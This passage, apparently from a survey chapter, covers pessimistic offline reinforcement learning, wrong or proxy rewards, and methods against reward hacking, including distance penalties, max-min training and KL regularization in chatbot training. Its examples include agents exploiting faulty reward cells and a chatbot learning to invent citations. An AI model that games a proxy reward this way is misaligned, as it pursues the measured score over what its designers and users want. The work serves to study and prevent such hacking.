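Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. They also tested a version with absolute pessimism, which judges each policy by its own lowest plausible value. On two data sets that mix expert and mediocre behaviour, the absolute version did worse than the data policy.

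| Data set | Data policy | Absolute pessimism | Relative pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, mixed with expert | 64.3 | 39.7 | 94.8 |
| hopper, mixed with expert | 64.7 | 46.5 | 111.9 |
| hopper, mediocre only | 44.2 | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 61.7 | 53.1 |

The absolute version did better on the mediocre hopper data, so relative pessimism doesn't always give the higher score. The advantage of relative pessimism is that β is easier to choose. In one hopper test, ATAC beat the data policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only in a narrow range. But the researchers selected the values of β behind the scores in the table by trying the policies out, which a strictly offline user can't do.

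Neither version matched the data policy on the human demonstrations, nor did any other offline algorithm in the comparison. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the agent's set of policies included none that behaves like the people who produced the data. If so, the agent can't fall back on a policy that scores zero, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### How recent methods set the degree of caution

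All these methods have a parameter that controls how cautious they are, and an offline agent can't tune it by trial and error. Some recent methods adjust it during training or from state to state.

Zhang and colleagues use the two Q-functions that many algorithms already train, and treat the lower of the two values as a lower bound. When computing targets, the agent moves its chosen action a small step in the direction that raises this bound. The largest allowed step shrinks to zero over training, on the view that a better policy needs less caution. They report that this improved TD3+BC and one other algorithm.

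*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) varies the level of caution between states. It builds on implicit Q-learning, which avoids untried actions by learning state values only from recorded ones. A setting τ between 0 and 1 determines whether a state's value reflects its typical recorded actions (τ = 0.5) or mostly its best ones (τ near 1). UNIQ trains several value functions and measures how much they disagree about each state. It then divides the disagreement by an error threshold that most held-out records stay below. UNIQ lowers τ for a state if this ratio is well above 1 and raises it if the ratio is well below 1.

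On nine D4RL tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2 and implicit Q-learning averaged 81.6, with UNIQ scoring higher on every task. Two methods that need more computation averaged 89.7 and 92.9. The evidence for the adaptive part is weak, though. UNIQ's results come from three training runs per task, while the other scores come from earlier publications. On one hopper task, UNIQ scored 101.6 in the main results but only 59.3 in a single run that Upadhyay used to test its components.

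UNIQ also subtracts a separate penalty from its targets, and Upadhyay still sets the penalty's strength task by task. A strength of 1 scored 77.4 on a walking task but 13.7 on that hopper task. A strength of zero scored higher on both (82.5 and 58.1), although Upadhyay concludes that no single strength is best everywhere. Over four tasks, choosing the strength for each task averaged 59.4, only slightly more than the 57.7 average with zero throughout.

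Comparing scores across papers is risky too. TD3+BC scores 25.2 on a walking task in Cheng and colleagues' results and 85.6 on the task of the same name in Upadhyay's, possibly because they used different versions of the data set.

### When people's comparisons supply the reward

The agent may also have to learn the reward from a limited data set. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the case where people see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \phi$, and that a person prefers response 1 to response 0 with probability

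$$\frac{e^{\,w\cdot\phi_1}}{e^{\,w\cdot\phi_0} + e^{\,w\cdot\phi_1}}.$$

The agent first finds the weights $\hat w$ that best explain the comparisons. It then considers all the weights within the margin of error and scores each policy by the worst of them:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat w\cdot(\phi_\pi - v) - c\,\left\|(\Sigma + \eta I)^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi - v)\right\|.$$

Here $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and $v$ is a reference vector. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which feature differences the comparisons covered, and a small number $\eta$ makes it invertible. The margin of error $c$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. This is the same kind of penalty as the one for an ellipsoid of possible weights around the proxy, but here the comparisons determine the ellipsoid's shape.

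The reference vector matters because comparisons show only differences in reward between responses. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so no number of comparisons can determine its weight. Without a reference vector and with η = 0.01, the penalties are about 10.05$c$ and 10$c$, and they grow without limit as η approaches zero. With the second response as the reference, the penalties are about $c$ and zero.

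Subtracting a constant reference vector can change the pessimistic choice, as it did for the worst-case planner. Zhu and colleagues say that it doesn't change the resulting policy, which is true if the agent maximizes the plain estimate. Suppose the estimated weight on the second feature is 0.5 and $c$ is 1. Without a reference, the first response leads by 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. With the reference, it scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the agent stays with the second response. With a hundred times as many comparisons, $c$ would be about 0.1 and the agent would switch to the first. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

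There is a problem with four actions in which an agent that trusts the best-fitting weights loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. In the same problem, the pessimistic agent's loss falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

Pace and colleagues extend the worst case to cover both the reward and the environment. Their error bound has one term that shrinks with more recorded transitions and another that shrinks with more human comparisons. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, split the error similarly for an agent that can request a few reward labels for existing records. New labels can reduce only the uncertainty about rewards, so the agent should use its few labels on states that the best policy would visit. That policy is not yet known, so the method looks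 for uncertain states from which the agent could reach others that currently seem valuable.

*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) allows different people to have different rewards. Its example is a model that learns from college students' preferences but will serve preschool children. The method adds features of the person, such as age and education, and assumes that a few hidden factors explain how these interact with features of the response. With 20 personal features, 4,096 response features and 5 factors, the parameter count in the error bound falls from 81,920 to 20,580, which would roughly halve the bound.

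### Why more labels don't settle what the designer meant

These guarantees assume that the data come from the true reward. Jin and colleagues require the recorded rewards to be those of the actual task. Zhu and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the true reward. Pace and colleagues assume this too, and also that the true reward is among the functions the agent can learn. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva treat each label as the true reward of that state and action. Under these assumptions, the agent's only problem is too little data, so a penalty that shrinks as data accumulate is appropriate.

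If the labels come from a proxy, the penalty still shrinks with more data, but the estimates approach the proxy's values instead of the designer's. Suppose the action that averages 0.9 is a route through mud, which has a value of 0.9 under the proxy but only 0.3 to the designer. The action that averages 0.6 is a dirt route, which has the same value under both. After 4 trials of the mud route, its pessimistic score is 0.4, so the robot takes the dirt route, which scores 0.5. After 100 trials, the mud route scores 0.8 and the robot takes it. After 10,000 trials, it scores 0.89. More data therefore favors the mud route more strongly, even though each trip on it is worth 0.3 less to the designer than a trip on the dirt route.

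To cover both kinds of error, the penalty would be $1/\sqrt{n} + b$, where $b$ is the proxy's largest possible error for that route. With $b$ = 0.6, the mud route would never score above 0.3 for long, however many trials it had. But the robot can't estimate $b$ from more labels by the same proxy. It needs different evidence, such as an answer from the designer or, in the lava example, a training map with lava on it. In Lee and colleagues' example, more labels from students give a more precise estimate of what students like, but they are evidence of children's preferences only if the assumed link between age and taste is correct.

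In practice the two kinds of doubt overlap. Designers tend not to have checked the proxy in situations that are rare in the data, so an agent that avoids those situations also avoids many of the proxy's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by training agents on deliberately wrong rewards. The overlap disappears when the data contain many examples of something the proxy gets wrong. A fixed behaviour penalty then has an advantage over a shrinking one because it keeps some protection if the recorded rewards are wrong, although it wastes good evidence if they are right.

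ATAC shows how the two aims can conflict. With β = 0, the critic ignores the recorded rewards, so the policy is at least as good as the data policy under the true reward too, provided the critic's functions include the true reward's Q-functions. For larger β, the same proof gives

$$(1-\gamma)\left[J(\pi) - J(\pi_D)\right] \;\ge\; -\beta\;\mathbb{E}_D\left[(\text{proxy reward} - \text{true reward})^2\right],$$

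where $J$ is the value under the true reward. If the two rewards differ by 0.2 on every record and β is 1, the policy could earn up to 0.04 less true reward per step than the data policy. More records from the same proxy don't reduce this possible loss. Yet to compete with the best policy that the data cover, Cheng and colleagues' theory sets β in proportion to the number of records to the power ⅔. With eight times as many records, β would be four times as large, and so would the possible loss.

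## Does staying close help when the reward is wrong?

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well offline agents do when the recorded rewards are badly wrong. They took standard data sets and replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. They trained agents on the altered data with ordinary offline algorithms and scored the agents by the true reward.

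In the hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot should move forward as fast as it can without falling over. At each step, the true reward is 1 point for being upright plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Trained on data from a mediocre policy, ATAC scored 84.8 with the true rewards, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. It scored 94.0 when zeros replaced the true rewards, 92.3 with random numbers and 91.5 with negated rewards. The negated rewards favoured falling over and moving backwards, yet the agent trained on them scored about twice as high as the policy that produced its data, which scored 44.3.

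### How pessimism makes up for a bad reward

A pessimistic agent gives low values to anything the records don't cover, so it has an incentive to avoid actions that could lead there later. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent comes close to solving a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{\mu(s_t,a_t)=0\}\right] \le 0.$$

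Here $\tilde R$ is the recorded reward, which may be wrong, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of records with state $s$ and action $a$. The sum is the discounted number of steps the agent takes outside the data support, and the constraint requires it to be zero. The paper calls this tendency to stay within the support the "survival instinct".

The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic agent does nearly as well as possible under every reward in a set of rewards that agree with the data but may differ elsewhere. One of them subtracts a large amount for every step outside the data, so an agent can do well under that reward only by staying within the data. The result covers ATAC, MOPO and several other algorithms, and it assumes that the data include everything the best policy would do.

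An agent needs more foresight to stay inside the data for a whole episode than to pick a recorded action at each step. Suppose a supervisor stops the robot whenever it comes within a step of lava. The records include some moves towards the lava but nothing after them. An agent that only imitates the records will sometimes repeat those moves. A pessimistic agent looks further ahead, finds no recorded way to continue and assumes the worst about what follows.

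Whether survival is worth anything to the designer depends on the data. Li and colleagues say that data have a positive bias if the policies that solve the constrained problem are also good under the true reward, whichever of the wrong rewards the agent trained on. Leaving aside approximation errors, the degree of bias is 1/ε if

$$\max_{\tilde R}\;\max_{\pi}\,\left[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\right] \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

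where $J$ is the value under the true reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and the inner maximum covers the policies that solve the constrained problem for $\tilde R$. Records of an optimal policy have an infinite degree of bias, because an agent can stay inside them only by acting optimally. But an expert who makes a terrible move once in a thousand steps may produce data without a positive bias. The terrible move is in the data support, so survival doesn't rule it out, although an imitator would rarely copy it.

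The researchers illustrate the idea with a small grid that contains a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. Recorded runs that touched the lava stopped at once, while the others continued to the end of the episode. An agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, learned the same policy with all three wrong rewards and reached the key each time, while an agent that imitated the data failed.

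The algorithm succeeds because it treats a run that ends early as if the missing steps had the lowest possible reward. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, the lowest reward is −1, and the rewards have the wrong sign. A run that touches lava at its third step gets +1 for the lava and −1 for each of the seven missing steps, for a total of −6. A run that reaches the key gets −1 for the key and has no missing steps, so its total is −1. The agent therefore prefers the key, even though the reward for touching lava is higher.

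### Which data sets have a positive bias

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 data sets from the D4RL benchmark and 15 from Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks. In Hopper, for example, the result depended heavily on the records.

| Hopper records | Algorithm | True rewards | True rewards, falls removed | Zeros | Random numbers | Negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
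| Mediocre policy | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Mediocre policy | Conservative Q-learning | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Many policies | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Many policies | Conservative Q-learning | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Random policy | ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |

The "falls removed" column is there because, before training on wrong rewards, the researchers also deleted the records in which the hopper fell. Otherwise the agent could have fallen and still stayed close to the outcomes in its training data. The fair comparison is therefore with an agent trained on the true rewards with the same records deleted.

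By that comparison, ATAC did about equally well with true and wrong rewards on the mediocre records. On the records of a random policy, most of ATAC's improvement over 5.6 came from the deletions. Once the falls were gone, conservative Q-learning did badly on the records of many policies even with the true rewards, so its failures there are weak evidence about wrong rewards. Li and colleagues suspect that its training becomes unstable when no episode has a marked end.

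When the data came from many policies, ATAC clearly needed the true rewards. Varied data contain many ways to survive, and most of them aren't what the designer wants. With negated rewards, PSPI, another provably pessimistic algorithm, kept the hopper upright for the full 1,000 steps but scored only 31.0, against 101.4 with the true rewards. The hopper probably stood still most of the time, since it earns a point for each step it stays upright.

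A related task, halfcheetah, has no falls, and every recorded run lasts 1,000 steps. Agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better on it than the recorded behaviour. On a mixture of mediocre and expert runs, conservative Q-learning scored 75.2 with the true rewards and 42.4 with negated ones. On the mediocre runs alone, it scored 42.7 with negated rewards. Apparently, it learned the worse of the two behaviours in the mixture because the negated rewards favoured it.

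On the robot-arm tasks, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally succeeded at least as often as an imitator. But Li and colleagues had modified the benchmark so that an episode ended in success when the arm reached its goal. In the original version, every run lasts 500 steps whether or not it succeeds, and they say that such data generally have no positive bias. So the way people record data can add information about the goal even if the reward labels contain none.

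They also tried to use the survival instinct for safety. In SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated tasks where unsafe behaviour has a cost, they deleted every record with a cost and trained ATAC on the rest with the true rewards. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of 16 data sets (barely on one), while the best specialized algorithm for each data set did so on 7. But on four circling tasks, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit.

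The results depend indirectly on the true reward, because Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of each algorithm's caution for every data set and type of reward and kept the one with the best true score. With negated rewards, they chose the smallest available β for ATAC on 11 of the 15 D4RL data sets, compared with 4 of 15 with the true rewards. A small β gives the recorded rewards little influence on the agent, and someone who didn't know the rewards were wrong would have no reason to choose it.

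The researchers suggest estimating a data set's bias from the lowest true return among agents trained on the three wrong rewards. The estimate is the best achievable return divided by the gap between it and that lowest return. If the best hopper score is 100, ATAC's results give 100/8.5, or about 12, for the mediocre records and 100/51.9, or about 1.9, for the varied ones. The measure can also show when an algorithm's high benchmark score depends little on the reward.

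Li and colleagues warn that an offline agent may misbehave even with the right reward if its data is biased against the user's intentions. For example, if every recorded robot drove across the lawn, a pessimistic agent won't switch to an unrecorded path, even with a correct penalty for grass. They raise the same concern about racial and gender biases, which are hard to correct by relabelling the data with a different reward. More varied data gives the agent more options, but also makes its choice depend more on the reward.

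### Penalizing unfamiliar states in a simulator

Laidlaw and colleagues study agents that can practise in a simulator, where they can try anything, including the hack, so they aren't limited by a shortage of data. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), is motivated by their lower bound. It maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty on the distance between the agent's occupancy measure and the base policy's.

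In a large environment, nobody can compute that distance directly. ORPO estimates it with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the agent's states and actions from those of the base policy. It repeats three steps:

1. It collects states and actions from the agent and from the base policy.
2. It trains the discriminator to output a number $d(s,a)$, which is high for pairs that more probably came from the agent. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of $u_\pi(s,a)/u_0(s,a)$, the ratio of the two occupancy measures.
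3. It updates the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning with the adjusted reward

$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\; e^{d(s,a)},$$

where $\hat\chi^2$ is the current estimate of the chi-squared divergence. Suppose the factor in front of the exponential is 0.1. A state that the agent visits as often as the base policy then costs 0.1, and one that it visits 20 times as often costs 2. The discriminator has to keep learning because the agent's behaviour changes with every update.

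Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in the traffic and insulin simulators and in three other environments. In pandemic control, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees all the tomatoes as watered. In the chatbot task, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table gives the true reward with chi-squared penalties, and higher is better.

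| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

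Without a penalty, the agent ended up worse than the base policy in all five environments. The occupancy penalty prevented this in every environment and allowed some improvement. The action penalty worked in traffic and the chatbot task and helped a little in the tomato task, but it did not help in pandemic control or insulin dosing.

The insulin result fits the earlier observation that repeated small reductions in dose can lead to dangerous glucose levels. An action penalty applies to each reduction separately, so the total penalty can stay low. A higher coefficient would stop the reductions but also discourage the small changes in dosing that help patients. The best action penalty, which used KL divergence, scored −73.4, slightly worse than leaving the base policy alone. The occupancy penalty applies to glucose levels that the base policy rarely produces. Training with it gained 25.0 points,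 compared with 29.2 for training on the true reward.

In pandemic control, training with these penalties missed most of the attainable improvement. Training on the true reward gained 9.6 points over the base policy, while the occupancy penalty in the table gained 1.1. The best variant, a KL penalty on states alone, gained 2.0, about a fifth of the gain from the true reward. This may be because good lockdown policies lead to situations the base policy rarely produces, so any penalty of this kind is large for those policies.

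For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. Their results show that a good coefficient exists in each environment, but a designer who can't observe the true reward might not find it. The scores are also medians of five runs, which can hide a bad run. In traffic, the KL penalty on states had a respectable median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, about what we would expect if one of the five runs had hacked the proxy completely.

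### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues compared ORPO with max-min training in the same five environments. Max-min training uses the exact worst case over all rewards with a given correlation to the proxy, instead of the looser bound behind ORPO. They also updated the max-min discriminator many more times, because an undertrained discriminator misestimates the agent's distance from the base policy.

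In the next table, the worst-case return is measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. The base policy's worst case is zero. The scores differ from those above because the researchers ran their own experiments.

| Environment | True return: base policy | True return: ORPO | True return: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
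| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Max-min training has a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, often by a very large margin. Its return under the true reward is higher than ORPO's in two environments and lower in three. The lower returns may result from training for the worst case, since the true reward in a simulator needn't resemble the worst one.

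Worst cases can reach the millions because chi-squared divergence becomes very large when the agent spends much more time than the base policy in places the base policy rarely visits. Suppose the agent spends 0.1% of its time in a place where the base policy spends one part in a trillion. The divergence from that place alone is about a million. Its square root is 1,000, so an adversary could take away several hundred standard deviations there. In the tomato grid, and partly in traffic, the researchers left out places the base policy hadn't visited, where the worst case would have no limit.

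All the worst cases in the table are below zero, so neither method guarantees an improvement over the base policy. Max-min training could in principle have returned the base policy and scored zero. Its negative scores therefore suggest that it didn't find the policy with the best worst-case score, because either the optimization was imperfect or the estimates were inaccurate.

Part of the improvement comes from the discriminator. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's discriminator for longer, ORPO's worst case rose from −27.5 to −8.8 in insulin dosing and from −19,600 to −13,500 in traffic. But the true return in traffic fell from −666 to −799, so a more accurate distance estimate doesn't always give better behaviour under a particular reward.

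The version of max-min training for known features guaranteed a gain over the base policy of 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in pandemic control when the adversary could use only the proxy's features. When the adversary could use the features of the true reward, which include commute times and political cost, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee failed because the designer left out features that mattered, which can also make feature matching fail.

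The researchers tested the policies under more typical rewards by sampling 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations with the proxy, in both traffic and pandemic control. In their plots, max-min training had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The version with known features did best at some correlations, around 0.3 in traffic and between 0.7 and 0.9 in the pandemic. The differences between the averages shrank as the correlation weakened. The test somewhat favours max-min training because the sampled rewards are the kind it prepares policies for.

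The results also depend heavily on the correlation the designer assumes. In the tomato grid, max-min training scored between 6.65 and 8.24 for assumed correlations from 0.2 to 0.6, beating the base policy's 5.96. At 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it scored between 0.13 and 1.02. In traffic, across eight assumed values from 0.1 to 0.8, it beat the base policy only at 0.3 and 0.4.

Liu and colleagues' rule is to pick the correlation with the best worst-case return. They picked 0.4 for the tomatoes and 0.3 for traffic, and both choices turned out well. The evidence for the rule is less clear in the tomato grid, where a correlation of 0.2 gave a better reported worst case (−0.7 instead of −1.4). However, the reported worst case leaves out time spent in places the base policy never visited, and the policy trained with 0.4 spent less time there.

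ORPO looks much worse when its coefficient comes from the formula. Liu and colleagues used the formula to compute the coefficient for each correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 in the tomato grid, and ORPO scored between 0.11 and 0.84, far below the base policy. Its score of 9.10 in the table required a coefficient from a wider search. The formula worked better in traffic, where ORPO beat the base policy at six of the eight correlations from 0.1 to 0.8.

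### When the hack is closer than the improvement

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) argue that staying near a safe reference creates a conflict between preventing hacks and permitting improvement. They have an interest in showing the weaknesses of distance penalties because they propose an alternative, but the conflict is real. In three simulated-robot tasks, a policy that stopped learning after its initial training did substantially worse than one that kept learning with the true reward.

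Modification-Considering Value Learning doesn't need a base policy. The agent first learns to predict rewards and long-term values from records that contain no hacking. Later, when it receives a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, it makes two temporary copies of itself and trains one with the new record and one without it. It simulates both copies and scores them by its current predictions. It keeps the record only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

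In one grid world, an agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives a reward of +5 each time the agent presses it. A copy of the agent that trains on this bonus learns to collect it repeatedly and pushes the box down. The original agent's existing predictions give this behaviour a low score, so the original agent discards the record. In a variant where collecting the bonus doesn't interfere with pushing the box up, the agent accepts all the records. A distance penalty can't directly distinguish these cases, because it measures how much the behaviour has changed, not how the change affects the original task.

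The method still relies on training-time experience. In another grid, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden cell. During initial training, a supervisor is always present and punishes the agent for crossing. Later the supervisor is present only half the time, but the agent still predicts that crossing is bad, so it rejects records that would teach it to cross when the supervisor is absent.

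Opryshko and colleagues tested four grid worlds and three robot tasks with ten runs each. The ordinary learners hacked the reward, while the new method performed about as well in all seven as an agent trained on the true reward. In the main experiments, however, the agent had the considerable advantage of simulating its copies with the environment's true dynamics. The researchers also built a hack-free version of every grid world for the initial training. Accepting a record is guaranteed to lower the true return by at most 2ε if the agent's predictions for both copies are within ε of the truth, but nothing ensures that ε is small.

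A short calculation shows when a distance penalty could do the same job. Take three fixed policies, which are the base policy, the intended improvement and the hack. Let $g$ be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and let $D$ be its distance from it. A penalty of weight λ gives each policy the score $g - \lambda D$, and the base policy scores zero. If the hack has the higher proxy gain, some weight puts the intended policy first exactly when

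$$\frac{g_{\text{intended}}}{D_{\text{intended}}} \;>\; \frac{g_{\text{hack}}}{D_{\text{hack}}}.$$

Suppose the intended policy gains 2 in proxy reward at a distance of 1 from the base policy, and the hack gains 10. If the hack's distance is 8, the intended policy scores highest for any penalty weight between about 1.14 and 2. If the hack's distance is 3, no weight achieves this. At a weight of 1.9, the hack scores 4.3 and the intended policy scores 0.1. At 3.5, both score below zero and the agent stays with the base policy. The penalty can therefore favor the intended policy only if the ratio of the hack's distance to the intended policy's distance is larger than the ratio of their proxy gains.

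This condition can be hard to meet. One of Opryshko and colleagues' grid worlds has diamonds worth +1, rocks worth −1, and a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock to +10. If an agent could collect equal numbers of either, the hack would have to be more than ten times as far from the base policy as the intended behaviour.

A trained agent could also mix policies, for example by following the base policy in 99% of runs and the hack in the other 1%. This would earn 1% of the hack's proxy gain. If distance is measured by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, as in ORPO, the mixture would also be at 1% of the hack's distance, so the ratio of gain to distance would stay the same. But $\chi^2$ without the square root would fall to 0.01% of its value for the full hack. With that penalty, a small enough amount of hacking always adds more proxy reward than the penalty takes away.

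The ratio also depends on how the designer measures distance. In insulin dosing, only the occupancy penalty could distinguish the hack from the improvement. The mediocre hopper records included moving forward quickly but not falling, so even a negated reward did no harm.

Staying close doesn't help if the base behaviour and everything near it are poor. On halfcheetah records from a random policy, conservative Q-learning scored 30.7 with the true rewards, 1.0 with every reward set to zero, and −5.4 with the rewards negated. Staying within those records didn't protect against the wrong rewards because most of the behaviour in them was useless.

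## Does the penalty used in language-model training do the same job?

The halfcheetah records came from a policy that could barely move. Staying close to the starting model looks more promising when training a chatbot, because that model already writes fluent and mostly sensible answers.

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a language model, called the starting model, to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning raises the chatbot's score under the reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the chatbot can improve its reward but is penalized for giving answers that the starting model was unlikely to give.

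### The objective and its solution

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the chatbot $\pi$ solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and β is now the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

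Taking logarithms gives $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the starting model with every answer's probability multiplied by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

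Suppose a user asks for a source that doesn't exist. The starting model admits this 90% of the time and invents a citation the other 10%. The reward model scores the honest answer 1 and the invented citation 3. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e = 2.45 and 0.1 × e³ = 2.01, so the trained model invents a citation 45% of the time. That falls to 23% with β = 2 and rises to 86% with β = 0.5. Adding the same amount to both scores wouldn't change these percentages, so this method doesn't need a separate reference point for the reward.

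### What counts as the baseline

The baseline is the text that the starting model would write. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard setting, in which the answers people compare are sampled from the starting model. People check the reward on the kind of answers that model writes, just as the designer in the lava example checked hers on maps of grass and dirt. In both cases, the agent stays near the situations that provided evidence about the reward.

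However, the designer was content with what her robot did on the training map, whereas nobody has approved the starting model's answers as a whole. Raters mark one answer in every pair as worse, and invented citations make up a tenth of the baseline in the example.

Like behaviour regularization in offline reinforcement learning, the KL penalty does not depend on how well the data establish an answer's value. If the starting model gives a certain kind of answer once in a thousand times, giving it every time raises the KL divergence to log 1,000, or 6.9 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), whether raters have judged that kind of answer often or never.

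Brekelmans and colleagues showed that a KL penalty protects against a certain set of wrong rewards. In the example, with β = 1, the trained model's average reward is guaranteed to be at least log 4.455, or 1.49, under every reward function in that set. But every function in the set gives the invented citation a reward of at least about 0.7. If the citation's true reward is −5, the trained model averages −1.7, compared with 0.4 for the starting model.

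### True quality against distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

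The proxy score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the true score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. So a model that goes twice as far as the peak, or four times as far in KL, is no better than it was at the start. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000.

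Gao and colleagues found that the true score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the KL penalty they added to reinforcement learning. The penalty made the model settle closer to that point, much as stopping the training early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

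Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the solution above in reverse. It treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward and trains the chatbot directly to make this quantity higher for the answers people preferred. β sets the balance between the distance penalty and the preferences (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for the length of answers, which a model can easily exploit, didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

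How far a model can safely move depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. A KL budget much larger than the logarithm of $pM$ gains nothing more. The budget should therefore grow very slowly, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 37%.

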